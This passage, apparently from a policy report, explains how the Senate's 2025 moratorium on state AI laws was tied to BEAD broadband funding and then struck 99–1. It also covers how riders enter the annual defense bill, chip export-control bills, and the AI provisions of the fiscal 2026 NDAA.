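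The main legal change was to subsection (q), which now applied only to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. At least on paper, this made the ban a condition of a grant, and a state could avoid it by not taking the money. The drafters also changed its name from "moratorium" to "temporary pause".

They also set aside $25 million of the $500 million for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, to negotiate bulk-purchase contracts for AI infrastructure. States that took the new money would have to use those contracts or get terms at least as good. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision get through. Democratic staff said the Congressional Budget Office had by then estimated a small budget effect for individual parts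 of the section. A requirement to buy cheaply is an ordinary grant term, so it probably made the whole section look more like a spending program.

The Senate Commerce Committee published the new text on June 25. In a one-page summary, it insisted that the pause applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take some of the new money. Cantwell replied that the text still held $42 billion "hostage".

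### Why the choice of pot mattered

BEAD has 56 eligible recipients: the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Divided evenly, the new $500 million comes to about $9 million each. The original $42.45 billion comes to about $758 million each, or 85 times as much.

The grants varied by state. Cantwell's analysis used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. If the department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the BEAD allocations, Utah would have been offered about $3.7 million. Its legislature could have turned that down and kept the disclosure law without much trouble, but few legislatures would give up $317 million for rural internet service to protect a disclosure rule.

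If only the small pot of money had been at stake, the states most willing to accept the pause would probably have been those with few AI laws to lose, while California and other states with major AI laws could have declined. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 25 that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", but an optional grant of $9 million could not have done that. The Center for American Progress (2025) noted that Lutnick's claim made sense only if every state had to accept the pause to get its broadband money.

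Republican Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, a rural state, told Politico that it was unclear whether the money involved was $500 million or $40 billion, and that "the difference is significant" (*Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans*).

### The reopened review

The disagreement was over subsection (p) of the June 25 text, which restricted money "made available to carry out this section". The Center for American Progress argued that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute, so the restriction would also cover the original $42.45 billion. The department had obligated that money to the states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. Since subsection (p) also covered spending by those companies, the department could have frozen the money before they spent it. The draft also required every state in the program to certify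 that it was complying with the pause, even if it took none of the new money.

Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that all the original money was already obligated and that the budget office had confirmed that the condition covered only the new $500 million (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025)). That was the sponsors' stated intent, but the budget office's job is to estimate costs, and a court or the Commerce Department could have read the words differently. Cruz's own talking points said the bill restricted states "collecting new BEAD money", which could describe either the original money or the new $500 million.

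The parliamentarian reopened the review within days of clearing the text. Cantwell told reporters on June 26 that the parliamentarian had asked the night before for the text to be rewritten. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called the second review "unusual but wonderful" in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Cruz's spokesperson would not discuss the consultations and accused Democrats of trying to "wishcast in public".

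Senate Democrats announced on June 27 that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* reported that the text would have to make this clear. The parliamentarian did not publish reasons, but the distinction fits the statute. The bill would appropriate the $500 million, so Congress could set the terms for spending it. Congress had already appropriated the $42.45 billion in 2021, so a new condition on that money would have changed state policy without being a term of any spending in the bill.

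Republicans released revised text the same day. According to the Center for American Progress, the revision fixed nearly every problem the think tank had found with the original funding.

### Two objections that remained

Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, thought the text still had two problems on June 30. They had described both in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), a commentary on the version the parliamentarian first cleared.

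The first was the power to take money back. Unlike the Center for American Progress, Bullock and Arnold read subsection (p) as covering only the new money and any later appropriations. They saw a larger risk in the draft's change to the program's existing deobligation rules, which would let the department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that was violating the pause, with no limit on which funds. A state that took its share of the $500 million and then broke the terms, even by accident, could lose all its BEAD funding. On average, a state would risk $758 million to get $9 million.

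They also described how the pause could apply to states that refused the new money. The department could already withdraw a grant for poor performance or wasteful spending. If it did that and then offered the money again, the pause would be a condition of the new award.

The sponsors conceded part of the first objection. On June 30, Cruz's office said that a state could lose its existing BEAD money only if it had taken the extra money, according to *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025). For states that took the extra money, this confirmed what Bullock and Arnold had said. The statement is also hard to reconcile with a ruling that the conditions could apply only to the new $500 million.

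Cantwell argued that states might not be free to decline the new funds, because Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted them. The published compromise did not require states to take the money. But all states still needed the department's approval before they could build, and their final plans were due on September 4. The department had also recently revoked its approval of three states' plans. Her concern looks more reasonable now, because a later Trump executive order used BEAD money against state AI laws.

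The second objection was that companies could enforce the pause themselves. Subsection (q) said that no covered state "may enforce" its AI laws, and did not make this depend on any decision by the Commerce Department, although supporters generally assumed that the department would decide how strictly to apply the pause. Nothing else in the BEAD statute made the loss of funds the only penalty.

Courts have let private companies rely on similar wording. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airline rates, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court sided with airlines that sued to stop Texas from applying its consumer protection law to fare advertisements. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could have asked a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or waited for the state to sue and used the pause as a defense.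 Either could have happened even if the Commerce Department had no complaint against the state.

This would have made the bargain much worse for states. The compromise text did not let a state return the money and resume enforcement, so a company could probably have invoked the ban for the full period, even if federal officials had lost interest in it.

Arnold and Bullock argued that allowing these private lawsuits also broke the Byrd rule, because such suits could not be a term of the grant. They thought the parliamentarian had not ruled on this, and they suggested stating in the text that the only penalty is the denial or withdrawal of the new money. Cruz's office answered questions about the broadband money in detail, but its replies in Broadband Breakfast did not address private lawsuits. The compromise text did not include the suggested change.

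### Supporters and opponents

Cruz's main argument was that one state should not be able to set AI rules for the whole country, as he wrote in a document quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). Technology and business groups agreed. The National Venture Capital Association told Thune that fragmented rules made things needlessly hard for startups. The National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement that the committee's Republicans circulated (*Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*).

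AI companies disagreed about putting broadband money at risk, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*. One company in favor argued that states would think harder before passing expensive mandates if they could lose federal grants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opposed the moratorium in an op-ed.

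Opponents came from both parties. Cantwell's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill* lists opponents ranging from the Teamsters union to the conservative Heritage Foundation. Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's total, signed a letter against the moratorium. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the effort and warned that the moratorium could "undo all the great work states have done" to protect people from misuse of AI.

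Forty state attorneys general also opposed it. A congressional hearing record reprints the letter their national association sent to House Speaker Mike Johnson on May 16, before the House had voted and before anyone had connected the ban to broadband. One of the attorneys general, Tennessee Republican Jonathan Skrmetti, said states had to act as "checks on what may well be the most powerful corporations in human history".

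Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove the provision. An Associated Press story carried by PBS quoted one parent as saying that, without federal action, the provision would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

Some Republican senators objected to the idea itself, so a redraft could not easily win them over. When Axios asked Hawley whether a narrower version might be more acceptable, he conceded that it might, then asked, "why are we doing this at all? I want to regulate." The Texas Tribune (2025) named Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the most ardent Republican opponents. An amendment to strike the provision needed a simple majority, so four Republicans would be enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it.

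### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Cruz needed to win back at least one of the four and concentrated on Blackburn. The two talked privately for about 20 minutes after a hearing on June 25. Blackburn wanted a shorter pause that exempted laws protecting children and musicians. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act to protect artists from AI imitations of their voices. On June 27 Blackburn's office said the talks had failed and that she would offer an amendment to strike the provision (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)). She and Cruz reached a deal two days later.

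Blackburn's office published the text as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. The text cut the pause from ten years to five. It also fixed the House bill's problem with generally applicable laws by letting a state keep such a law without showing that the law's purpose was to help AI. Its examples included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

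The exemption covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a later commentary with the same main title, concluded that the compromise probably failed to protect the laws it named. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI companies and AI-generated imitations, so it places most of its burden on AI by design. Arnold and Bullock considered whether the burden condition applied only to the last item in the list, judge-made common law, but decided that the punctuation suggested otherwise. There was also little reason to worry that general common law would single out AI.

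A different court might have read the list differently. But companies could have sued over every borderline state law and, under Bullock and Arnold's reading of the private-enforcement problem, would not have needed the Commerce Department's help. A coalition of more than 130 child safety and consumer groups made a similar objection the next day (*What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*).

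The compromise had defenders. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argued that a long list of precise exemptions would have led to demands for more until the proposal collapsed. Lutnick praised the new language on June 30.

The agreement lasted about a day. Late on June 30 Blackburn withdrew, saying that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to CFO Dive. She wanted Congress to pass federal rules, including the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, before overriding state laws.

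### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, to offer an amendment striking the whole section, including both the pause and the $500 million. The Senate reached it shortly after four in the morning on July 1, during the vote-arama. Cruz said he regretted that they could not agree and suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios (2025) reported.

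The amendment passed 99–1 at 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

The 99 votes against the moratorium, often cited as a measure of its unpopularity, overstate the opposition, though nobody knows by how much. Cruz had conceded before the vote. Once the deal had collapsed and the amendment was certain to pass, a senator who favored the pause had little to gain by going on record against the attorneys general and most Republican governors. A contested vote would probably have been close, with Blackburn and three or four other Republicans deciding it.

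The Senate passed the rest of the bill that day, 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### Whether the Byrd rule killed the moratorium

The moratorium lost on a Senate amendment that needed only a simple majority, not because of the Byrd rule, as is commonly said. The parliamentarian cleared the moratorium on June 21, and again on June 27 with the limit on the money. Democrats could still have raised the two open objections on the Senate floor, but they did not need to, because the moratorium's sponsor could not find the votes to defeat the amendment.

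The Byrd rule had a large effect on what the Senate voted on. The House had passed a ban covering every state. Before any senator voted on that ban, Cruz turned it into an offer of money to get a text past the parliamentarian, and then limited the offer to about $9 million for an average state. If the June 27 text had become law, a state could have kept its AI laws by declining the money.

The rule probably also reduced support for the ban. The sponsors attached the ban to broadband money because a budget bill could not include it on its own, so rural senators had to worry about their states' internet grants. Even people who wanted a pause disliked the method. The International Center for Law & Economics statement *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* called the method possibly "the least-harmful option, given procedural constraints" but also "a blunt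 instrument".

Without the Byrd rule, the House text might have reached the Senate floor unchanged, but it might still have lost. The attorneys general and Blackburn had objected to it in May, and Hawley's complaint was unrelated to broadband. But Republicans like Cramer would have had one less reason to hesitate, and the margin was small enough for that to matter.

The effort continued in the House after the 99–1 vote. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, responded, "We're still gonna work it," according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog. Later that year House Republicans tried again with the annual defense bill, where the Byrd rule does not apply.

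## How unrelated provisions get into the annual defense bill

Few formal rules limit what goes into the annual defense bill, the NDAA, so party leaders and the heads of a few committees mostly decide. In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to use the bill to override state AI laws. They no longer had to satisfy the Byrd rule, but they gave up after about two weeks.

### What makes the bill must-pass

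Congress treats government funding bills as must-pass because agencies have to stop much of their work when the money runs out. The NDAA's must-pass status is harder to explain, since the bill does not supply the Pentagon's money and nothing shuts down when it is late. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026 without an NDAA, and the armed forces kept operating.

The military does need some parts of the annual defense bill. The legal authority for many military bonuses expires every December 31 unless Congress renews it, and the Pentagon generally cannot start a construction project that Congress has not authorized. But Congress could deal with both in a few pages, so they do not explain why the bill is thousands of pages long.

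Habit and self-interest probably explain much of why unrelated provisions get into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and no committee chair wants to end the run. By December, many members also have a provision they want in the bill. Each provision gives someone another reason to vote for the bill, which makes it more likely to pass and so attracts more provisions.

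In December 2020, Trump vetoed that year's NDAA, partly because Congress had refused to use it to repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto, the only time it did so in his first term.

The bill can still stall for months. On July 14, 2026, Senate Democrats kept the fiscal 2027 version off the floor because they opposed the war with Iran. The vote to proceed was 50–46, ten short of the 60 needed (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Blocking the bill in July had little downside for Democrats, since Congress usually finishes it in December.

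### From committee to a final text

The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write their own bill. In the House, seven subcommittees draft sections on subjects such as cyber policy and shipbuilding, and the chair drafts the rest. The full committee then considers amendments in a single long session. The June 2026 session lasted 14 hours, and members offered about 900 amendments, according to Mitchell and Timotija's *House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate*. The committee approved the bill 44–12.

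The Rules Committee listed at least 316 amendments for the House floor debate in 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows individual recorded votes on 19 of them. Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, combined most of the others into five packages, each with up to 40 minutes of debate. If the packages contained nearly all the remaining amendments, each amendment got at most about 40 seconds of debate on average.

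The majority also uses this stage to keep out amendments it dislikes. In 2025 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained that the Rules Committee had excluded every amendment with only Democratic sponsors, according to Fox News' *Trump to rename Defense Department as Department of War*.

After the Senate committee reports its own bill, the bill's managers combine the amendments that both parties accept into one large manager's amendment. Senators who are not on the committee often get their provisions into the bill this way.

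Negotiators then must combine the two bills. The formal method is a conference committee, but in recent years the leaders of the two Armed Services committees have usually negotiated in private and put the result into another bill. In 2025 they used a Senate bill about removing one man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas. The House deleted its contents and inserted the NDAA.

The negotiators published that text on Sunday, December 7, and the House passed it on Wednesday. It ran to 511,792 words, according to the GDELT Project's *Loading The Entire 3,100-Page National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA)*, or about 34 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. House rules normally give members 72 hours to read a bill before a vote, and they had to vote for or against the whole text.

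Negotiators can drop a provision during these talks even if it passed one chamber. O'Connor, who tracks Taiwan policy for a research group at George Mason University, wrote a post with separate sections on the Taiwan provisions that negotiators removed from the House and Senate versions.

### The formal limits

The House can waive its germaneness rule, which bars amendments on subjects unrelated to the bill. In 2022 a New Jersey Democrat proposed an NDAA amendment giving shoppers the right to pay cash for purchases under $2,000, one of several unusual proposals described in Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022). It did not become law.

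A conference committee may not add a subject that neither chamber included in its version of the bill. The House can waive this rule by majority vote and the Senate with 60 votes. The rule does not apply when leaders negotiate informally and put the result in another bill. Neither chamber's 2025 defense bill would have overridden state AI laws. Leaders did not hold a formal conference, which would have needed a waiver to add such a provision.

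**Other committees' jurisdiction.** If the defense bill contains provisions under another House committee's jurisdiction, that committee can claim the right to review the bill, which takes time. The Armed Services Committee therefore leaves such provisions out or asks that committee's chair for a letter giving up the claim. These claims matter less once House and Senate negotiators are writing a final text, and party leaders can bring that text to the floor without any committee's approval.

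A determined majority in the House could set aside any of these rules, and the Senate can set aside its versions with 60 votes, which the bill needs anyway.

### The informal limits

Negotiators generally add a provision from outside defense policy only if the leaders of the committees responsible for its subject agree. In practice, these are the chair and the senior member of the other party on the House committee and their Senate counterparts, whom staff call the four corners. No rule requires their consent, but the Armed Services leaders have little reason to start a fight over another committee's subject when they are trying to finish their own bill.

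Leaders also need to win votes, which poses different problems in each chamber. In the House, the majority party normally has to pass the rule for debating the bill without minority votes, so a handful of its members can stop the bill. The December 2025 rule passed 215–211 after four Republicans changed their votes from no to yes, according to Fox News' *House passes $901B military defense bill after Republican revolt collapses*. If two of the four had held out, the vote would have tied and the rule would have failed.

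The bill then passed 312–112. Eighteen Republicans voted no, and the party had only about 220 seats, so the bill needed Democratic votes. In the Senate, it needed 60 votes for cloture. An unrelated provision therefore has to be acceptable to the most rebellious members of the majority and to many in the minority.

Dissenting members can also use this leverage to add provisions. In July 2026 a group of House Republicans held up the NDAA to press for the SAVE America Act, an elections bill. NOTUS's *House OKs a $1 Trillion Defense Bill in a Tight Vote* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson agreed to merge the two bills to end the revolt. The rule required the House clerk to add the elections text to the defense bill after the House passed it. Democrats on the Rules Committee tried to remove that requirement but lost the vote 8–4. One Republican called the arrangement a "procedural head fake" because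 the Senate could take the elections text out.

Support from congressional leaders is not enough to get a provision into the bill either. In late 2024 Johnson and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, worked on a package of AI provisions to add to a must-pass bill. The package never materialized, and few AI provisions made it into that year's NDAA, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

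### The attempt to override state AI laws

In mid-November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to preempt state AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and told Congress to put a federal standard in the defense bill or pass it separately. Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also wanted preemption.

The opposition was much the same as in the summer. On November 25, 36 state attorneys general from both parties urged congressional leaders to reject the idea. Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed it, as did Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and most Democrats. Supporters had still not published a text, so wavering members could not examine the wording or bargain over exemptions.

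On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the NDAA "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that leaders were looking for another. A shortage of votes is a more likely reason for the change than the provision's subject. AI rules for private companies have little to do with defense, but the NDAA carries plenty of unrelated policy, and Scalise had been willing to use it two weeks before.

Adding preemption to the bill would have made it harder to pass in both chambers. Greene was one of the four Republicans who at first voted against the rule on December 10, when the leaders could lose only one more vote and still win. Preemption would have given her a reason to hold out, and only one other Republican would have had to join her to defeat the rule. In the Senate, Republicans held 53 seats, so without Hawley they would have needed at least eight Democrats for cloture. Those Democrats would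 have had to accept a provision that their party had just helped to defeat 99–1.

Committee leaders were also divided. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee had jurisdiction over preemption. Their chairs, Brett Guthrie and Cruz, supported it, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had led the fight against the moratorium. As a result, the four corners could not reach their usual agreement.

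Leaders could have put preemption in the final text anyway and dared members to vote down the whole defense bill. People usually fear this tactic with must-pass bills, and it might have worked, since many members who disliked the provision would have hated to vote against the military. But it would have put a bill that leaders needed at risk over an optional provision. Trump instead turned to an executive order, complaining that the country could not stay ahead with "50 States, many of them bad actors" involved in making the rules (quoted in The Hill, 2025).

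### Chip export controls in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the same negotiators dropped another AI provision, the GAIN AI Act, which was in the defense bill the Senate had passed in October. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with support from the White House.

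Passing one chamber did not protect the GAIN AI Act from Trump's objection. He would have to sign the final bill, Republican negotiators were reluctant to fight him over one section, and no member had to vote on removing it.

In 2026 its sponsor, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and other senators tried again with three bills. Faisal describes them:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, one of Nvidia's most advanced lines, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also address Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in data centers abroad.
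- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, so that officials can find smuggled ones.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls of their own.

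These bills were better prepared than the preemption proposal, and each had a public text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In July, the managers of the Senate defense bill planned to include all three bills in their manager's amendment, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

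Banks also described the AI OVERWATCH Act as writing Trump's existing export restrictions into law. That description probably made the bill harder for the White House to oppose than the GAIN AI Act, which would have imposed a new duty on American companies. Writing the restrictions into law would also make them last longer, because a president could no longer loosen them without Congress.

Spy allegations about a person close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped the three measures. Huang disputes that this person worked for China. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that all three were up for inclusion in the fiscal 2027 bill.

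The three bills had wide support in both parties, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, but they still needed a last approval from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Scott had never publicly backed them before December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. He signed off shortly before opening a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the earlier bill.

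Negotiators weakened the MATCH Act to reach agreement. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement for US permission.

### The package of December 2026

By early December the negotiators' text included the chip measures, but the defense bill was in trouble. The House had passed its $1.15 trillion version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, with six Democrats in favor. The Senate committee approved a $1.14 trillion version in June, but the full Senate never passed it. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) attributes the delay to Democratic opposition to the Iran war and to the growth in defense spending. Most senators have therefore had no chance to vote on amendments to this year's bill.

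Senate Majority Leader John Thune proposed passing the NDAA as part of a larger package. Government funding runs out on the night of Friday, December 11. On December 3, Thune started moving a shell bill, a bill whose text senators intend to replace. This lets the Senate's waiting periods run while negotiators are still writing. Thune wanted the new text to include the NDAA, a continuing resolution to keep agencies open into early 2027, a five-year farm bill and other measures.

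Sponsors of unrelated provisions usually treat the NDAA as the vehicle for passing them. This year the NDAA itself needed the threat of a shutdown to pass, because too many senators were prepared to let it wait. Thune said it could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on" (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

The package also tied the chip measures to unrelated disputes. Democrats offered to fund replacements for the Pentagon's munitions in exchange for blocking money for offensive operations against Iran. Senate Republicans were reportedly becoming more open to the offer, but it was unclear whether Trump or House Republicans would accept it. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right Republicans, called the plan a "mess" and demanded a funding bill with nothing attached. House leaders also reportedly preferred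 a separate funding bill, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*.

As of Monday, December 7, no deal existed. Banks was telling audiences that the chip provisions were "baked into that bill", in remarks reported by IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The provisions were in the negotiators' text, but it was not yet clear which bill would carry that text. If Congress passes only a continuing resolution, the NDAA will need its own floor time before January 3, when it and the chip bills lapse. The chip bills would have a fair chance in the next Congress, since Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three, but their sponsors would have to start over with new committee chairs.

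### Whether this is a good way to make AI policy

The best argument for attaching provisions to the defense bill is that they usually wouldn't become law otherwise. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and only about 300 become law on their own. Thune made this argument for the December package, saying that with more time the Senate could have moved some of the bills separately, "but we are out of time".

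In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) measured how often bills become law as provisions of other bills, which they call legislative hitchhikers. Their software compared the text of bills that had not passed with laws enacted in the same Congress, over two decades, and flagged laws that contained an entire bill.

About half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers, inserted into other bills, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an article by the same three researchers. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one bill that became law. Sponsors of hitchhikers were much more likely than sponsors of standalone laws to be in the minority party or to hold no leadership post. More Senate bills passed inside House bills than on their own.

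The real figure is probably higher than half, because the study counted only complete bills from the same Congress. It missed laws that borrowed part of a bill and ideas that returned in a later Congress, as with the GAIN AI Act and its successors.

These results weaken the common view that attaching provisions to must-pass bills is an abuse, because this is how members without power over the agenda normally pass legislation. But the study tracks which bills pass, not whether anyone read them. It suggests that hitchhikers are less visible and so are probably judged more on their merits than on party advantage. This may often be right, but it is a guess, and low visibility helps lobbyists as well as careful legislators. Nvidia, for example, defeated the GAIN AI Act in private talks after the Senate had publicly passed it.

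The objections about scrutiny and accountability are also strong. Members cannot study 3,000 pages in three days, and voters cannot tell what a representative thinks about AI from a vote on the whole NDAA. Greene admitted that she had voted for the 2025 budget bill without knowing about the moratorium, which shows that members can miss even a provision that affects every state.

The weight these objections deserve depends on what happened to a provision before it reached the defense bill. The hitchhikers in the study had all been introduced as bills, with a sponsor and a public text, and so had the chip measures. Two of the chip measures had passed a House committee almost unanimously, months before anyone had to vote on the final package, and companies had time to object. Attaching them to the NDAA mainly saves floor time. Even so, negotiators rewrote the MATCH Act's servicing rules privately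 and late in the process, and the public record of those changes is thin.

The November 2025 preemption proposal had none of this preparation. If leaders had put it in the final text, members would have had about three days to work out which state laws it displaced, and no way to amend it. The need for votes from both parties kept it out that time. That protection is weaker when leaders of both parties support a provision, or when it is too obscure for anyone to organize against.

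## What defense bills have made law on AI

Most of the AI provisions that Congress has enacted through defense bills require the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI, test the models it uses, stop using certain foreign products and report to Congress. A few also affect private companies through conditions in Pentagon contracts, but they have little effect on companies that sell nothing to the government.

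### A civilian AI law in a defense bill

The broadest of these laws, the National AI Initiative Act, has little to do with defense. It was part of the fiscal 2021 defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over Trump's veto. The act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and authorized about $6 billion over five years, mostly for the National Science Foundation. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, which NIST published in 2023.

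The act made that framework voluntary for companies, which probably explains why the act met so little resistance. No industry had much reason to lobby against research money and optional guidance. The senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the House science committee had also sponsored the act as a separate bill in 2020, so the committee with jurisdiction supported it. The initiative ends in January 2031 unless Congress extends it.

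### The AI sections of the fiscal 2026 act

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many are meant to speed up the military's use of AI, such as a pilot program that uses commercial AI to maintain ground vehicles, described in the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the act, *The FY26 NDAA*. The six sections in the table do more to govern how the Pentagon uses AI. Most of the dates come from Basumallik and colleagues.

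| Section | Who must act | Deadlines | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1535: AI Futures Steering Committee | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as co-chairs | Set up by April 1, 2026; report to Congress by January 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |
| 1533: model assessment | A team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer | Set up by June 1, 2026; framework by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 | December 31, 2030 |
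| 1534: sandboxes | A task force under the same officer | Set up by April 1, 2026; brief Congress by August 1, 2026 | January 1, 2030 |
| 1513: security requirements for contractors | The Defense Department, with industry and academia | Status update by June 16, 2026 | None listed |
| 1061: notice of autonomous-weapons waivers | The Defense Department | 30 days after each waiver | None listed |
| 1532: ban on certain foreign AI | The Defense Department and its contractors | 30 days after enactment | None listed |

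Under Section 1535, **the steering committee** must prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee's members come from the Pentagon's senior leadership, including under secretaries and deputies from the military services. Their report must forecast how current models could lead to AGI, assess how such systems would affect military operations, and propose a policy for adopting and governing them, with safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions. The committee must also study what adversaries, mainly China, are doing.

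Congress requires the committee only to meet once every three months and deliver one report, and gave it no staff or budget of its own. Even if the Pentagon set it up on time, it would meet only three or four times before the report was due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its members will hand the work to subordinates, who might cover the topics Congress listed but put off the hard disagreements. After the report is due, the committee will exist for another 11 months with nothing it has to produce. Those months could matter more than the report if members used them to put the policy into practice, but they will probably produce little unless someone in Congress keeps asking about the committee's work.

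**The model assessment team** must write a standard framework for judging the AI models the Pentagon uses, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. Section 1533 also requires guidelines for models the department might buy. But Congress set no minimum for performance or safety, so the team could write a framework that every current model passes. Congress also didn't define important terms such as "governance structures". Leaving the details open is defensible, since a technical threshold in a statute would soon be out of date and only another law could change it.

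The section's coverage is harder to defend because the duty to assess models applies only to "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. It would not cover a model that 50 analysts used to help choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, and suggest that Congress ask how the department will judge those systems.

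The schedule is also slow for AI, because the first assessments are due two years after enactment and developers release new frontier models many times a year. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement to bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline was October 3, eight months before the team's framework is due. The Pentagon may therefore settle how it buys models before it has the standards that Congress ordered for judging them.

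**The sandbox task force** promotes isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting live systems. Section 1534 covers staff with little technical skill as well as experts, which suits an organization that wants most of its employees to use AI. The section does not address how to move a tool that works in a sandbox into real operations.

### What the public knows about the 2026 deadlines

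Five of the deadlines in the table fell between April 1 and August 1, 2026, and there is little public evidence of whether the Pentagon met them. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the steering committee existed. The Pentagon may still have met that deadline, because section 1535 does not require it to tell anyone when it sets up the committee. Section 1533 is better designed because it requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone, but the committees do not have to publish those briefings.

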